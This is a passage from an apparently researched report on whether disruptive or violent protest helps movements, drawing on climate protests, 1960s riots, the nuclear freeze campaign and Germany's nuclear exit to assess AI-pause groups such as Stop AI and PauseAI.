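| Named the environment as a top problem for Britain | 13% | 26% |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | 50% |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | 49% |

Concern about climate change and willingness to act did not measurably change. The jump in the first row is probably inflated, because people who have just read about climate protesters are likely to have the environment in mind. Vandeweerdt thinks the drop in the last row may reflect a feeling of "I'm not like these environmentalists" rather than a loss of interest in the environment. The trial reported no results on support for moderate groups, so it provides evidence about the cause but not about the flank effect.

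Disruptive protests may reduce support for the protesters' specific demand even when they raise concern about the broader cause. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Vandeweerdt in which people read about activists who had blocked a Danish road to oppose new motorways. Afterwards, these readers ranked climate change as a more important problem but were also more likely to support new motorways. A blockade demanding a ban on AGI might similarly make people more worried about AI but less supportive of a ban.

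Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign shows that disruption can draw wide attention to a group even though few people may learn what it demands. Berglund and colleagues found that newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a surge in coverage of the group. In a survey of 250 people that July, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people (7%) could roughly state its demand, an end to new licences. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably in a separate survey, while 82% agreed that climate change was important.

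Opponents also deliberately linked moderates to the protesters. The Conservative energy secretary called the Labour Party, which wanted to end new oil and gas licences, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Support for a ban on new licences fell in the summer of 2023, mainly among Conservative voters, and had recovered by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security, rather than the protests, caused the fall, because so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was asking for. Labour later took office and kept its policy. Stop AI credits Just Stop Oil with that result, but Berglund and colleagues say nobody can know whether the parties would have taken different positions without the protests.

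Just Stop Oil's campaign may have done more harm to the right to protest. Ministers cited the group to justify stricter protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. In one survey, only 29% of people favoured prison for nonviolent disruption in general, such as blocking a road, but in a survey specifically about Just Stop Oil, a majority welcomed the harsh sentences.

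### What happens if the flank is armed?

Armed groups do not seem to help the nonviolent campaigns they operate alongside. Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mainly nonviolent, maximalist campaigns in NAVCO. Of the 48 that had an armed group active alongside them, either within the movement or separately, 22 succeeded (46%), compared with 35 of the 58 without one (60%). A gap at least this wide would appear about 14% of the time by chance alone, and the gap remained statistically insignificant after they allowed for other differences between campaigns.

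An armed flank could still hurt a campaign by reducing participation, since larger campaigns were more likely to win. Campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for those without one, after adjusting for each country's population. But low turnout could instead have led some activists to take up arms.

Their case studies suggest that an armed flank can both help and hurt the same campaign, as in the Philippines in the 1980s and in the later years of the struggle against apartheid. If the harms and benefits cancelled out, the statistics would show no effect. Gamson's study of American protest groups, which were closer to reform campaigns, found that less militant groups did not have better chances when more militant ones were on their side. Neither study supports the idea that moderates win because their opponents fear the more militant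 groups.

### How can an unpopular protest help?

Insulate Britain's roadblocks were unpopular, but moderate groups gained ground afterwards and policy on home insulation changed. The contrast with Insulate Britain may have helped the moderates, but they could also have benefited from attention to the issue alone. A journalist covering a roadblock over insulation needs someone to explain how draughty British homes are, and an established charity can do that without defending the roadblock. Ministers can then work with the charity and deny that they gave in to the protesters. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that in this kind of positive effect, the topic becomes more prominent and "all boats rise".

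Insulate Britain's name also helped, because anyone who heard it learned the demand. "Just Stop Oil" was easier to misread as a call to stop using oil at once. Even people who disliked the protesters could also support insulation for their own reasons, such as lower heating bills.

The last step, from attention to policy, is the hardest to attribute to the protests. Energy prices rose sharply in Britain in 2021 and 2022, which gave any government a reason to insulate homes. To isolate the flank effect, researchers would need to know what the moderate groups would have achieved during the price rise without the roadblocks.

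### Have hunger strikes and blockades helped moderate AI groups?

In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI, targeting AI companies rather than governments. One of them, Michael Trazzi, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week. He told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that activists put pressure on a company "by coming every day, by actually being annoying". He saw the media and online attention to his fast as a sign of public support. Trazzi has since organised lawful marches for Stop the AI Race, whose demand is among the mildest in the movement.

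This evidence doesn't show whether the hunger strikes changed support for PauseAI, ControlAI or any other moderate group. No published study seems to have surveyed the public before and after a hunger strike or blockade over AI. Research on roadblocks is also a poor guide to the effects of hunger strikes, because a fast is legal and mostly harms the person fasting. It therefore gives bystanders less reason for anger and may make other activists look less committed rather than more reasonable.

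Stop AI's blockades are closer to what researchers have tested, since the radical animal rights group in the American experiment also kept people out of company offices. Stop AI may lose less support by blocking OpenAI's entrance than by blocking a road. According to the preprint *Disrupting the "wrong" target?*, people see climate protests as less just when they disrupt people who don't deserve it, and then support the activists less. Young and Thomas-Walters (2024), in *What the climate movement's debate about disruption gets wrong*, argue that it matters more whether a tactic disrupts powerful decision-makers. Blocking a door inconveniences an AI company, but the company can wait for the police to remove the protesters. Trials can keep a blockade in the news longer, as they did for Just Stop Oil, though nobody has measured whether Stop AI's court cases have done so.

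A flank effect on public opinion requires people to know of both groups. Everyone in the American experiments did, because the researchers had just described them. Suppose a blockade raises support for a moderate group by four points on a 100-point scale among people who have heard of both groups. If two thirds of the public have, as might be true of Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, average support rises by about 2.7 points. If only 2% have, it rises by 0.08 points, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. News coverage of a blockade could introduce the public to a moderate group, but only if reporters quote that group.

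People who know little about AI activism may also confuse the groups, because Stop AI, PauseAI and Stop the AI Race have similar names despite their very different rules. When OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat linked to a Stop AI member, PauseAI also felt the need to condemn violence. Anton Leicht has warned that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". If Stop AI's blockades led to stricter protest laws, those laws would apply to PauseAI's marches too.

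*Strength in Weakness* argues that weak radical flanks tend to make a movement's centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and muddle its message. Stop AI is a weak flank by any standard, but that may not protect the moderates, because the movement's centre is weak too. PauseAI's largest known march drew at most about 1,000 people, so one dramatic blockade could attract more attention than all the lawful groups together.

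Organisations such as large unions and children's charities could gain more from the contrast with disruptive protesters, because the public already knows and trusts many of them. But few of them are campaigning for a pause. If a blockade made their demands look more reasonable, the most likely result would be rules on jobs or chatbots rather than limits on training more powerful models.

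## What does violence do to a protest movement's cause?

Violence usually reduces support for a protest movement among people who aren't firmly committed to it. In the United States in the 1960s, it probably also reduced votes for the party that backed the movement's demands. The main counterexample is the Los Angeles riot of 1992, after which nearby voters became more willing to pay for public schools.

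Success rates from NAVCO can't establish how violence affects a protest movement's cause, because they compare mostly unarmed campaigns with armed rebellions. Studies of riots in democracies are closer to AI groups' situation, but the best-known incidents linked to opposition to AI, a reported threat and an attack on an executive's home, are much smaller than a riot and different in kind.

### How did riots change the news and the vote?

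Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. His theory concerns a minority that cannot win elections alone and has to reach the majority through the news. Disruption attracts reporters, and the protesters' tactics influence whether those reporters write about rights or disorder. He expected police attacks on peaceful marchers to increase coverage and keep it focused on rights. If protesters were violent, he expected stories about disorder, even when the police were violent too.

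Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police to lose their tempers in front of the cameras. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief held his officers back. When some protesters threw bricks and bottles there in July 1962, the *New York Times* reported it on the front page. Martin Luther King called off further protests and declared a day of penance.

Wasow took his protest data from two databases, one based on the *New York Times* and the other listing black-led protests with at least 30 participants and some injury or property damage. The period had more than 750 violent protests. He compared the timing of protests in the databases with 274,950 front-page headlines from seven other newspapers, speeches in Congress, and polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem.

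The share of people who named civil rights in polls rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. Concern about crime and riots reached about 41% in August 1967. Nonviolent protests helped predict headlines and speeches about civil rights the next day, while violent protests helped predict headlines and speeches about riots. Wasow also tested the opposite pairings, such as violent protests with civil rights headlines, and found no significant relationship in 17 of 18 tests. Violent protests did not significantly predict poll results, possibly because monthly data are too coarse to show which came first.

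Wasow then compared the wording of 3,213 newspaper articles about 500 protests. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common in articles about violent ones. The *New York Times* gave violent protesters more articles, longer articles and pages nearer the front, even after he allowed for violence by the police, but more of that coverage was about disorder.

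Wasow measured the effect on votes using each county's Democratic share in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, since the Democrats had become the party of civil rights. He counted a county as exposed if a protest took place within 100 miles of it in the two years before an election. He compared each county with itself over time, which removes the influence of county traits that didn't change. He also matched exposed counties with similar unexposed ones, and ran separate tests on counties that were at least 90% white, where the results mostly reflect white voters.

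| Counties near | Change in Democratic share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent protests, 1964–1972 | +1.6 to +2.5 points |
| Violent protests, 1964–1972 | −2.2 to −5.4 points |
| Violent protests in April 1968, direct comparison | −1.6 to −1.8 points |
| Violent protests in April 1968, estimated from rainfall | −5.6 to −7.9 points |

The April 1968 estimates cover 137 violent protests that followed King's assassination on 4 April. Because riots might have broken out mainly in places where voters were already turning against the Democrats, Wasow used rain as a natural experiment, as Madestam and colleagues had done for the Tea Party. Rain in the week after the assassination made riots less likely, and he used this effect to estimate how riots changed the November vote in mostly white counties. Rain earlier in April, or after 10 April, when few riots took place, was not significantly related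 to the vote.

### Did riots elect Richard Nixon?

Nixon, the Republican, narrowly beat the Democrat Hubert Humphrey in 1968. Wasow simulated that election 10,000 times as if the April riots had not happened. In each county exposed to the riots, he raised Humphrey's share by about 1.96 points and reduced Nixon's by the same amount. Humphrey won 7,519 of the simulations. In the most common result, he gained Delaware, Illinois, Missouri, New Jersey and Ohio, whose 84 electoral votes raised his total to 275, five more than he needed.

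The simulation suggests that a shift of about two points would probably have been enough for Humphrey to win. It does not test whether the riots caused a shift of that size, so the 75% figure is not the probability that they decided the election. The simulation varies the size of the effect only slightly. Humphrey's extra votes nearly always fall within about 5% of their average of 763,040, whereas Wasow's estimates of the effect of the April riots range from 1.5 to 7.9 points.

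Wasow also assumed that every vote Humphrey lost because of the riots went to Nixon. Some may have gone to George Wallace, a segregationist who ran as a third candidate. Moving a vote from Nixon to Humphrey closes the gap between them by two votes, while moving one from Wallace closes it by only one. If many of the lost votes went to Wallace, Humphrey would have won fewer of the simulations.

### How reliable are these estimates?

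The rainfall result is the least certain part of the study. Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* argues that weather can affect votes in other ways. Wasow's tests with rain from other weeks answer part of this objection, because a lasting difference between wet and dry places should have appeared in those weeks too.

But those tests cover only two other periods, far fewer than Madestam and colleagues tried, so a coincidence of geography is harder to rule out. The tests also can't rule out something particular to the week after the assassination, such as rain keeping people away from peaceful vigils as well as riots. Wasow's data include only 18 nonviolent black-led protests in the four weeks after King's death, too few for him to separate their effect from that of the riots.

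The rainfall estimates are also at least three times as large as those from the direct comparison. Riots that rain could prevent may have had unusually large effects, or rain may have influenced the vote in some other way. The smaller estimates are safer to use, and a loss of about two points could still decide a close election.

A writer for Current Affairs (2020) argued in a public dispute with Wasow that the choice of questions to study influences what people conclude. Asking which tactics won white votes treats a riot as a tactic that somebody chose. Many of the rioters in April 1968 were reacting to the murder of Martin Luther King Jr., and no civil rights organisation could have called the riots off. Wasow's study is good evidence about the consequences of riots but less useful as advice to a movement's leaders.

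Riots affected more than votes. Wasow cites research that found higher welfare spending after riots in some conditions, and research that credits the sense of crisis with persuading business and political leaders to support affirmative action. But riots brought demands for repression too. A week after King's death, Congress passed a civil rights act that included an anti-riot measure backed by conservatives.

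The political scientist Ryan Enos told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that people should be cautious about comparing the 1960s with the present, because racial tension was near its peak then and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones. Wasow says that fewer violent protests might have had a different effect, or none.

### Who stops supporting a movement after a riot?

Evidence from Spain suggests that a single riot can reduce support for a protest movement. The 15-M movement, which began on 15 May 2011, occupied city squares to protest against austerity and the political establishment, and was mostly nonviolent. In *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, Muñoz and Anduiza (2019) studied a riot that broke out unexpectedly during a face-to-face survey. The survey was not timed around the riot, so people interviewed before it should resemble those interviewed afterwards.

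A four-day riot in Barcelona reduced support for a protest movement by 12 points, according to Peace Science Digest's *Movement Violence Can Lead to a Decline in Public Support*. The drop was concentrated among weak supporters, opponents and people who were indifferent, and was smallest among core supporters.

This comparison is cleaner than Wasow's but imperfect. People who are hard to reach tend to be interviewed late and may differ from everyone else. Other news from those days could also have affected the answers, and one survey cannot show whether the lost support later returned.

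Activists who want to know how a violent act will look are likely to ask other activists, who are core supporters and therefore the people it puts off least. This may help explain why the activists Feinberg and colleagues studied expected extreme tactics to win public support.

A 2018 experiment by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg suggests that people lose sympathy for violent protesters because they see them as less reasonable and so identify with them less. Participants read about clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the anti-racists were violent, participants thought them less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less, while support for the white nationalists rose. Violence by the white nationalists did not have the same effect, because participants already considered them very unreasonable.

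So a group with a good reputation has more to lose from violence than a group that people already dislike. The experiment also suggests that violence can help the protesters' opponents, who in a dispute over AI would be the companies and their executives.

### Why did the Los Angeles riot increase support?

On 29 April 1992 a jury acquitted four white police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating Rodney King, a black motorist. The riot that followed killed 54 people over five days and caused more than $1 billion in damage. About a month later, California's primary ballot included proposals to borrow money for public schools and for universities. Two similar proposals had been on the June 1990 ballot.

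The political scientists Enos, Kaufman and Sands used these four votes to estimate the riot's effect. They reasoned that voters would connect public schools with the needs of poor black neighbourhoods but would not connect universities with them. Any general change in attitudes to education spending should affect both, so they subtracted one change from the other:

effect = (change in support for school spending) − (change in support for university spending)

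If support for schools rose by two points while support for universities fell by three, the effect would be five points. A positive result therefore doesn't necessarily mean support for schools rose by that amount.

| Voters | Estimated effect on support for school spending |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles basin, within about 30 km of the riot's origin | +4.9 points |
| Black voters in the basin | +7.3 points |
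| White voters in the basin | +2.8 points |
| Los Angeles County as a whole | +0.3 points |
| San Francisco County | −0.9 points |
| California as a whole | −0.4 points |

The figures for black and white voters are estimated from precinct totals because ballots are secret. Within the basin, the effect was larger closer to where the riot began. The Monkey Cage's *Will the violent yellow vest protests backfire* (2018) reports that voters in the rest of California, who had seen the same events on television, did not increase their support.

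The riot seems to have worked mainly by bringing new people to the polls. Record numbers of Angelenos, especially black residents, registered to vote immediately afterwards, most of them as Democrats. In a survey under way when the riot began, black residents did not support education spending more after the riot than before. The survey included too few white residents to reliably measure any change in their support.

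Enos, Kaufman and Sands could not separate the riot's effect from the effects of everything that came with it, including anger at the verdict and the arrival of federal troops. They also compared a riot with no riot, and large peaceful marches against the verdict might have brought out as many voters, or more.

The Los Angeles results are compatible with Wasow's. He studied white voters up to 100 miles from a riot, while the gains in Los Angeles came from people who lived nearby, especially those who shared the rioters' grievances. Across the whole county, the effect was close to zero. A riot could therefore help pass a local school funding measure while turning suburban voters against the presidential candidate the protesters prefer.

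AI groups have little of what made the Los Angeles result possible. The rioters came from a large local population with a shared grievance, and within weeks that population could vote on spending that many voters could see as a remedy. The rioters attacked people but did not single out named decision-makers. People who fear AI are scattered across the country, and a pause would restrict an industry rather than pay for something in their neighbourhood.

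### Has violence hurt the campaign against AI?

Two incidents may have led the public to associate opposition to AI with violence. In the first, a threat led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices in November 2025, and both Stop AI and PauseAI then condemned violence.

The second was more serious. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) reports that a 20-year-old man threw an incendiary device at a San Francisco residence early on 10 April 2026. The residence was the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The federal complaint alleges that the man had travelled from Texas to kill him. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that the device set fire to an outside gate, and that within an hour the man allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn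 it down. Neither incident that day injured anyone.

The man faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, that carry 19 years to life in prison, and two federal charges that carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported his plea to the state charges. His lawyers say that he was having a mental health crisis and that the case is "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The district attorney disputes that description and calls the attack targeted. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and the man had not been convicted at that point.

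Wasow's findings suggest that such an attack will bring coverage, much of it about crime. One report of the July hearing, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), fits that pattern. It covers the charges, the evidence and the accused man's mental health, and mentions his opposition to AI companies in half a sentence. Earlier reports gave his views more space and quoted his writing about "our impending extinction". A few reports can't show how the press covered the attack overall, and court reporters would cover any attempted murder case in much the same way.

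The Spanish study is a better guide than Wasow's to how much harm one incident can do, since Wasow's covers the riots of the 1960s, which numbered in the hundreds. If the same pattern holds for AI, committed members of PauseAI will stay, and the people most likely to stop supporting the cause are those who vaguely favour regulation but have never thought much about it. A campaign that needs votes in a legislature depends on those people. But a crowd rioted in Barcelona, the city where the movement was active, and the public may be less likely to blame a movement for an attack by one disturbed man.

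Whether people blame the movement may depend on what connects it to the violence. Stop AI could disown a member who made threats, and PauseAI could point to a code of conduct that forbids violence. Neither group can as easily disown the belief that AI may soon kill everyone, because its members hold it. Opponents can argue that anyone who takes that belief seriously will be tempted to use force. The groups answer that violence would make a pause less likely, and the evidence from the 1960s and from Spain supports that claim.

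The April attack happened on a known date and without warning, so researchers could measure its effect using Muñoz and Anduiza's method. They would need a poll on AI regulation whose interviews began before 10 April and continued afterwards. The main difficulty would be that other AI news in the same days could also have moved opinion, in either direction. Comparing people who had heard of the attack with people who had not would help only a little, because those who follow the news closely probably already held different views about AI.

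## Did protest restrain nuclear weapons and nuclear power?

Protest pushed the American government to talk about nuclear arms control in the 1980s and probably made it more willing to negotiate. It did not win the freeze that campaigners wanted, and how much it contributed to the treaties that followed is disputed. Protest against nuclear power helped close every reactor in Germany but hardly slowed construction in France.

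### How did the Nuclear Freeze campaign grow?

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published in April 1980, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that she wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

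According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and a fellow activist planned the campaign for 1980 to 1984. They planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups, then the wider public, and to enter electoral politics last. Irreplaceable's plan for AI follows much the same order between 2026 and 2029.

Local activists in western Massachusetts collected 12,000 signatures and put the proposal on the ballot in November 1980, although national leaders thought it was too soon. The organisers had called it a "moratorium", but one of them told WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that they later chose "freeze" as the better word. The proposal won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, won the presidency the same day, and the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities he carried, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned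 With*.

The nuclear freeze campaign put its headquarters in St. Louis, away from the established peace groups of the East Coast, to look more mainstream. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. The International Disarmament Institute estimates that between 750,000 and one million people marched in New York on 12 June. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. About 18 million Americans voted, and 60% of them supported the freeze, according to NukeWatch.

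Congress was less helpful. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution that left the two governments to decide "when and how" to stop. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze that autumn. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election, and by then news coverage had fallen sharply.

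The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to a freeze. But in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Wittner credits the movement with a large part in the treaty and in the later cuts to both arsenals.

### Did the campaign lead to arms control?

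The best-documented part of Wittner's argument is that the freeze campaign worried the White House. In memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library, the national security adviser wrote that the freeze was possibly the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official, Red Cavaney, warned on 16 April 1982 that it was likely to overshadow every issue except jobs in public debate. Officials set up a group to oppose the freeze and campaigned against the state referendums. Robert McFarlane, who led that group, told Wittner in 1999 that they had seen the freeze as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election.

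The campaign probably changed Reagan's language too. The day after Cavaney's memo, Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." But one White House aide recommended borrowing the freeze's language to "win the propaganda battle", so Reagan's new language is weak evidence that his views had changed. By November he was claiming that foreign agents had helped start the campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it.

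The effect on policy is harder to establish, and some of it was unwelcome to campaigners. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the United States from missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him as a "uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Maar argues that the plan took over the movement's moral appeal, because Reagan also promised to end the nuclear threat.

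The best evidence that protest made Reagan want a deal comes from the memoirs of George Shultz, his secretary of state. Shultz recalled Reagan saying in autumn 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. The remark links the idea to political pressure, but it is a single conditional sentence in a book published ten years later.

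Reagan may have wanted to abolish nuclear weapons anyway. Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson take this view in their histories of his presidency, though Maar objects that they neglect domestic politics. Reagan's private beliefs could explain why he was willing to go so far with Gorbachev, but they explain less well why he softened his tone in April 1982, when the freeze was spreading fast, and again in early 1984. Gorbachev cannot have caused those changes, because he took power only in March 1985. Other events could explain them. Reagan wrote in his diary, for example, that the nuclear war film *The Day After* had left him "greatly depressed".

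Others credit military strength. Reagan argued that a freeze would "remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously", and the INF Treaty gives this argument some support. In 1981 he had proposed the zero option, under which the United States would keep new missiles out of Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, the American missiles arrived in 1983, and four years later both sides agreed in the treaty to give theirs up. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and the United States with none of that type to trade.

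Timing is also a problem for the argument from strength, because the Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived and agreed to a treaty only under Gorbachev. Protest may also have influenced the original offer, the zero option. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* reports that the White House was already worried in 1981 about European demonstrations against the missiles. Maar notes that most observers thought Reagan expected the Soviet Union to refuse the zero option. If so, protest helped prompt an offer that became hard to withdraw once a Soviet leader accepted it. Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) argues more broadly that protest has made American governments more willing to negotiate over arms.

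Wittner argues that the movement also influenced Gorbachev, who met its leaders often and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, doctors and scientists. But Gorbachev had reason to flatter Western campaigners, and the arms race's heavy burden on the Soviet economy gave him another reason to limit it. The groups he credited also extend well beyond the American freeze campaign.

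The documents suggest that the campaign had a real but limited effect. It made arms control politically necessary for Reagan, at least in public, which probably helped bring about talks. The claim that it produced the INF Treaty is much weaker, because the treaty came five years after the campaign's peak and needed a new Soviet leader. David Meyer, who wrote a book on the campaign, judged the result "both less and more than what most activists imagined possible" in *Froze and Reversed the Arms Race, June 12 anniversary* (Politics Outdoors, 2022).

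### Why did protests against nuclear power get different results?

Movements against nuclear power had similar aims in most Western countries, which makes them useful for studying the effect of political institutions. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) compares Sweden, the United States, France and West Germany by how easily outsiders could influence decisions and how well each government could carry out its decisions. Outsiders have more influence where, for instance, several parties compete or the legislature is independent. Governments can carry out decisions more easily where administration is centralised, the state controls the economy and courts do not interfere.

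The table gives his expectations, as summarised by Honda (1997), in *Political Process Approach*.

| Country | Open to outsiders? | Able to carry out decisions? | Expected tactics | Expected policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Work within the system | Much |
| United States | Yes | No | Work within the system | Little |
| France | No | Yes | Confrontation | Little |
| West Germany | No | No | Confrontation | Little |

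"Little" policy change meant different things in different countries. The French government ignored its opponents and kept building. The American and West German governments did not adopt their opponents' policies either, but they could not complete all their planned reactors. German opponents delayed reactors through the courts, nuclear waste laws and the powers of the federal states, according to Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe*. But Kitschelt found no case in the United States or West Germany where an appeals court had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (2024) notes that France also had many antinuclear lawsuits in the 1970s, so suing was not enough on its own.

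A rival theory is that governments protect nuclear power when they have no strong oil companies to rely on. Kitschelt replied that this fits France and the United States but not West Germany or Sweden, which had weak energy industries and still retreated from their nuclear plans.

Sweden fits Kitschelt's theory poorly. It held a referendum in 1980 and promised to close its reactors by 2010, which looked like the large policy change he expected. But by 1987 twelve reactors supplied nearly half its electricity, and several were still running long after the deadline. An open government may drop a promise to protesters as quickly as it made it when opinion changes.

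Fixed institutions also cannot explain why a movement rises or falls. In the 1970s the French movement was the strongest in Europe, and its members crossed the Rhine in 1975 to help Germans occupy the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue and Its Impact* reports that by the late 1980s German activists dominated the few protests left at French reactors. France's constitution had not changed in between, but the Socialist Party had taken office in 1981 and then backed nuclear power, which left the movement without a major ally.

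Kolb points out in *Protest and Opportunities* that nearly all such studies compare some or all of the same four countries. They leave out countries where protest was weak, such as Belgium, and countries that never built a reactor, such as Denmark and Ireland. This selection bias makes it hard to tell whether a stronger movement is more likely to succeed. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, which covers more countries, concludes that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy.

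### Did protest stop reactors, or did costs?

Koopmans and Duyvendak compared the share of electricity that governments in 1974 planned to get from nuclear power with the share they got in 1988.

| Country | Planned in 1974 | Actual in 1988 | Part of plan achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 132% |
| France | 68% | 70% | 103% |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | 84% |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 72% |
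| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | 44% |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 11% |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | 0% |

The shortfall between the reactors governments planned and those they built is a rough measure of what antinuclear movements achieved only if most governments would otherwise have built about what they planned. But Britain missed its target by more than West Germany did, even though Britain's antinuclear movement was very weak and West Germany's protests were enormous. Britain's delays came from problems inside the industry. The plans also date from just after the 1973 oil crisis, when governments expected electricity use to grow much faster than it did, so some of the reactors that protesters take credit for stopping would never have been built anyway.

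Costs were a major reason nuclear power declined in the United States, where utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. *Government Credible Commitment to the Nuclear Power Industry* (2017) examines why the American industry declined when countries with similar public opposition, including France and Japan, kept promoting theirs. Kitschelt would answer that the American government was less able to protect the industry from delay.

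Protest and cost are also not fully separate causes, because delay is expensive. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a nearly finished reactor at 10% interest. If a lawsuit delays the opening by three years, the debt grows to

$1 billion × 1.1³ ≈ $1.33 billion

The utility then owes a third more before it has sold any electricity. An accountant would record this as a cost overrun, although protesters caused it. But design changes, poor management and new safety rules also delayed reactors, so estimating how much of the extra cost protest caused requires a history of each project.

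The effects of accidents are easier to separate from those of protest, because one accident can affect many countries at once. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, winds spread fallout unevenly across Western Europe, and radiation in parts of France rose to as much as 400 times the normal level. Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests in four countries before and after the accident. Protests rose sharply in West Germany, slightly in France and Switzerland, and not at all in the Netherlands.

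When the Chernobyl accident happened, West German activists were already campaigning against a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, where 80,000 people had demonstrated less than a month earlier. They had an organisation, a target and the support of a major party, all of which the French movement lacked.

In the Netherlands, the accident came shortly before national elections, when the choice of a site for two new reactors was already controversial. The government quickly postponed the decision, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. The government made this concession because it feared voters, not because of demonstrations, so a study that counted only demonstrations would miss it.

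### How did Germany come to close its reactors?

Protesters at Wyhl won, and the reactor planned there was never built. In 1980 activists from campaigns like this one founded a national Green Party, which entered parliament three years later. German electoral law helped, because it gives seats to any party with at least 5% of the vote.

The Greens then competed with the Social Democrats for voters who opposed nuclear power. The Social Democrats had supported nuclear power in government, but they came out against Wackersdorf in 1984 and, after Chernobyl, called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. The utilities abandoned Wackersdorf in 1989, when sending the fuel to France had become cheaper. The Greens and Social Democrats governed together from 1998 to 2005 and passed the first phase-out law in 2002.

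Angela Merkel's conservative government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) describes how, after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, huge antinuclear protests broke out and the Greens threatened to defeat Merkel's party in state elections. Merkel suspended the extension within days. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes to lead the government of Baden-Württemberg, the state where Wyhl is. Parliament then approved a new phase-out by a large majority, and the last reactors closed in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl.

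Fukushima led Merkel to change course in 2011, but Germany had already passed a phase-out law in 2002. That law would have closed the last reactors at about the time they actually closed, so the accident's main effect was to cancel an extension of their operating lives that was less than a year old. France kept its reactors after the same accident. The difference was that Germany had a party that owed its existence to the protests and had spent three decades making nuclear power politically difficult to support.

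Germany's exit from nuclear power is some of the best evidence that protest can lead to the end of a technology in one country, though we can't know whether it would have happened without the Greens. It also took far longer than people who fear AI think they have. Campaigners in Britain and the United States mostly can't follow the same route, because a small party with support spread across the country wins few seats or none there.

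### Which tactics recur?

The freeze campaign and the German movement both gave politicians a reason to fear losing votes. In Germany the threat came from a rival party. In the United States it came partly from churches, because Reagan had won over many Catholics who usually voted Democratic. When the Catholic bishops were preparing a public letter against the arms race in 1982, an unsigned memo circulated in the White House warning of losses among Catholic voters in 1984. But a broad coalition also gives opponents more ways to divide it, and the memo recommended stressing abortion, on which the bishops agreed with Reagan, to split them from the freeze.

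Unions were slower to join. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, declined to endorse California's freeze proposal in 1982 and backed the national campaign only in 1983. By then 25 national unions had backed it.

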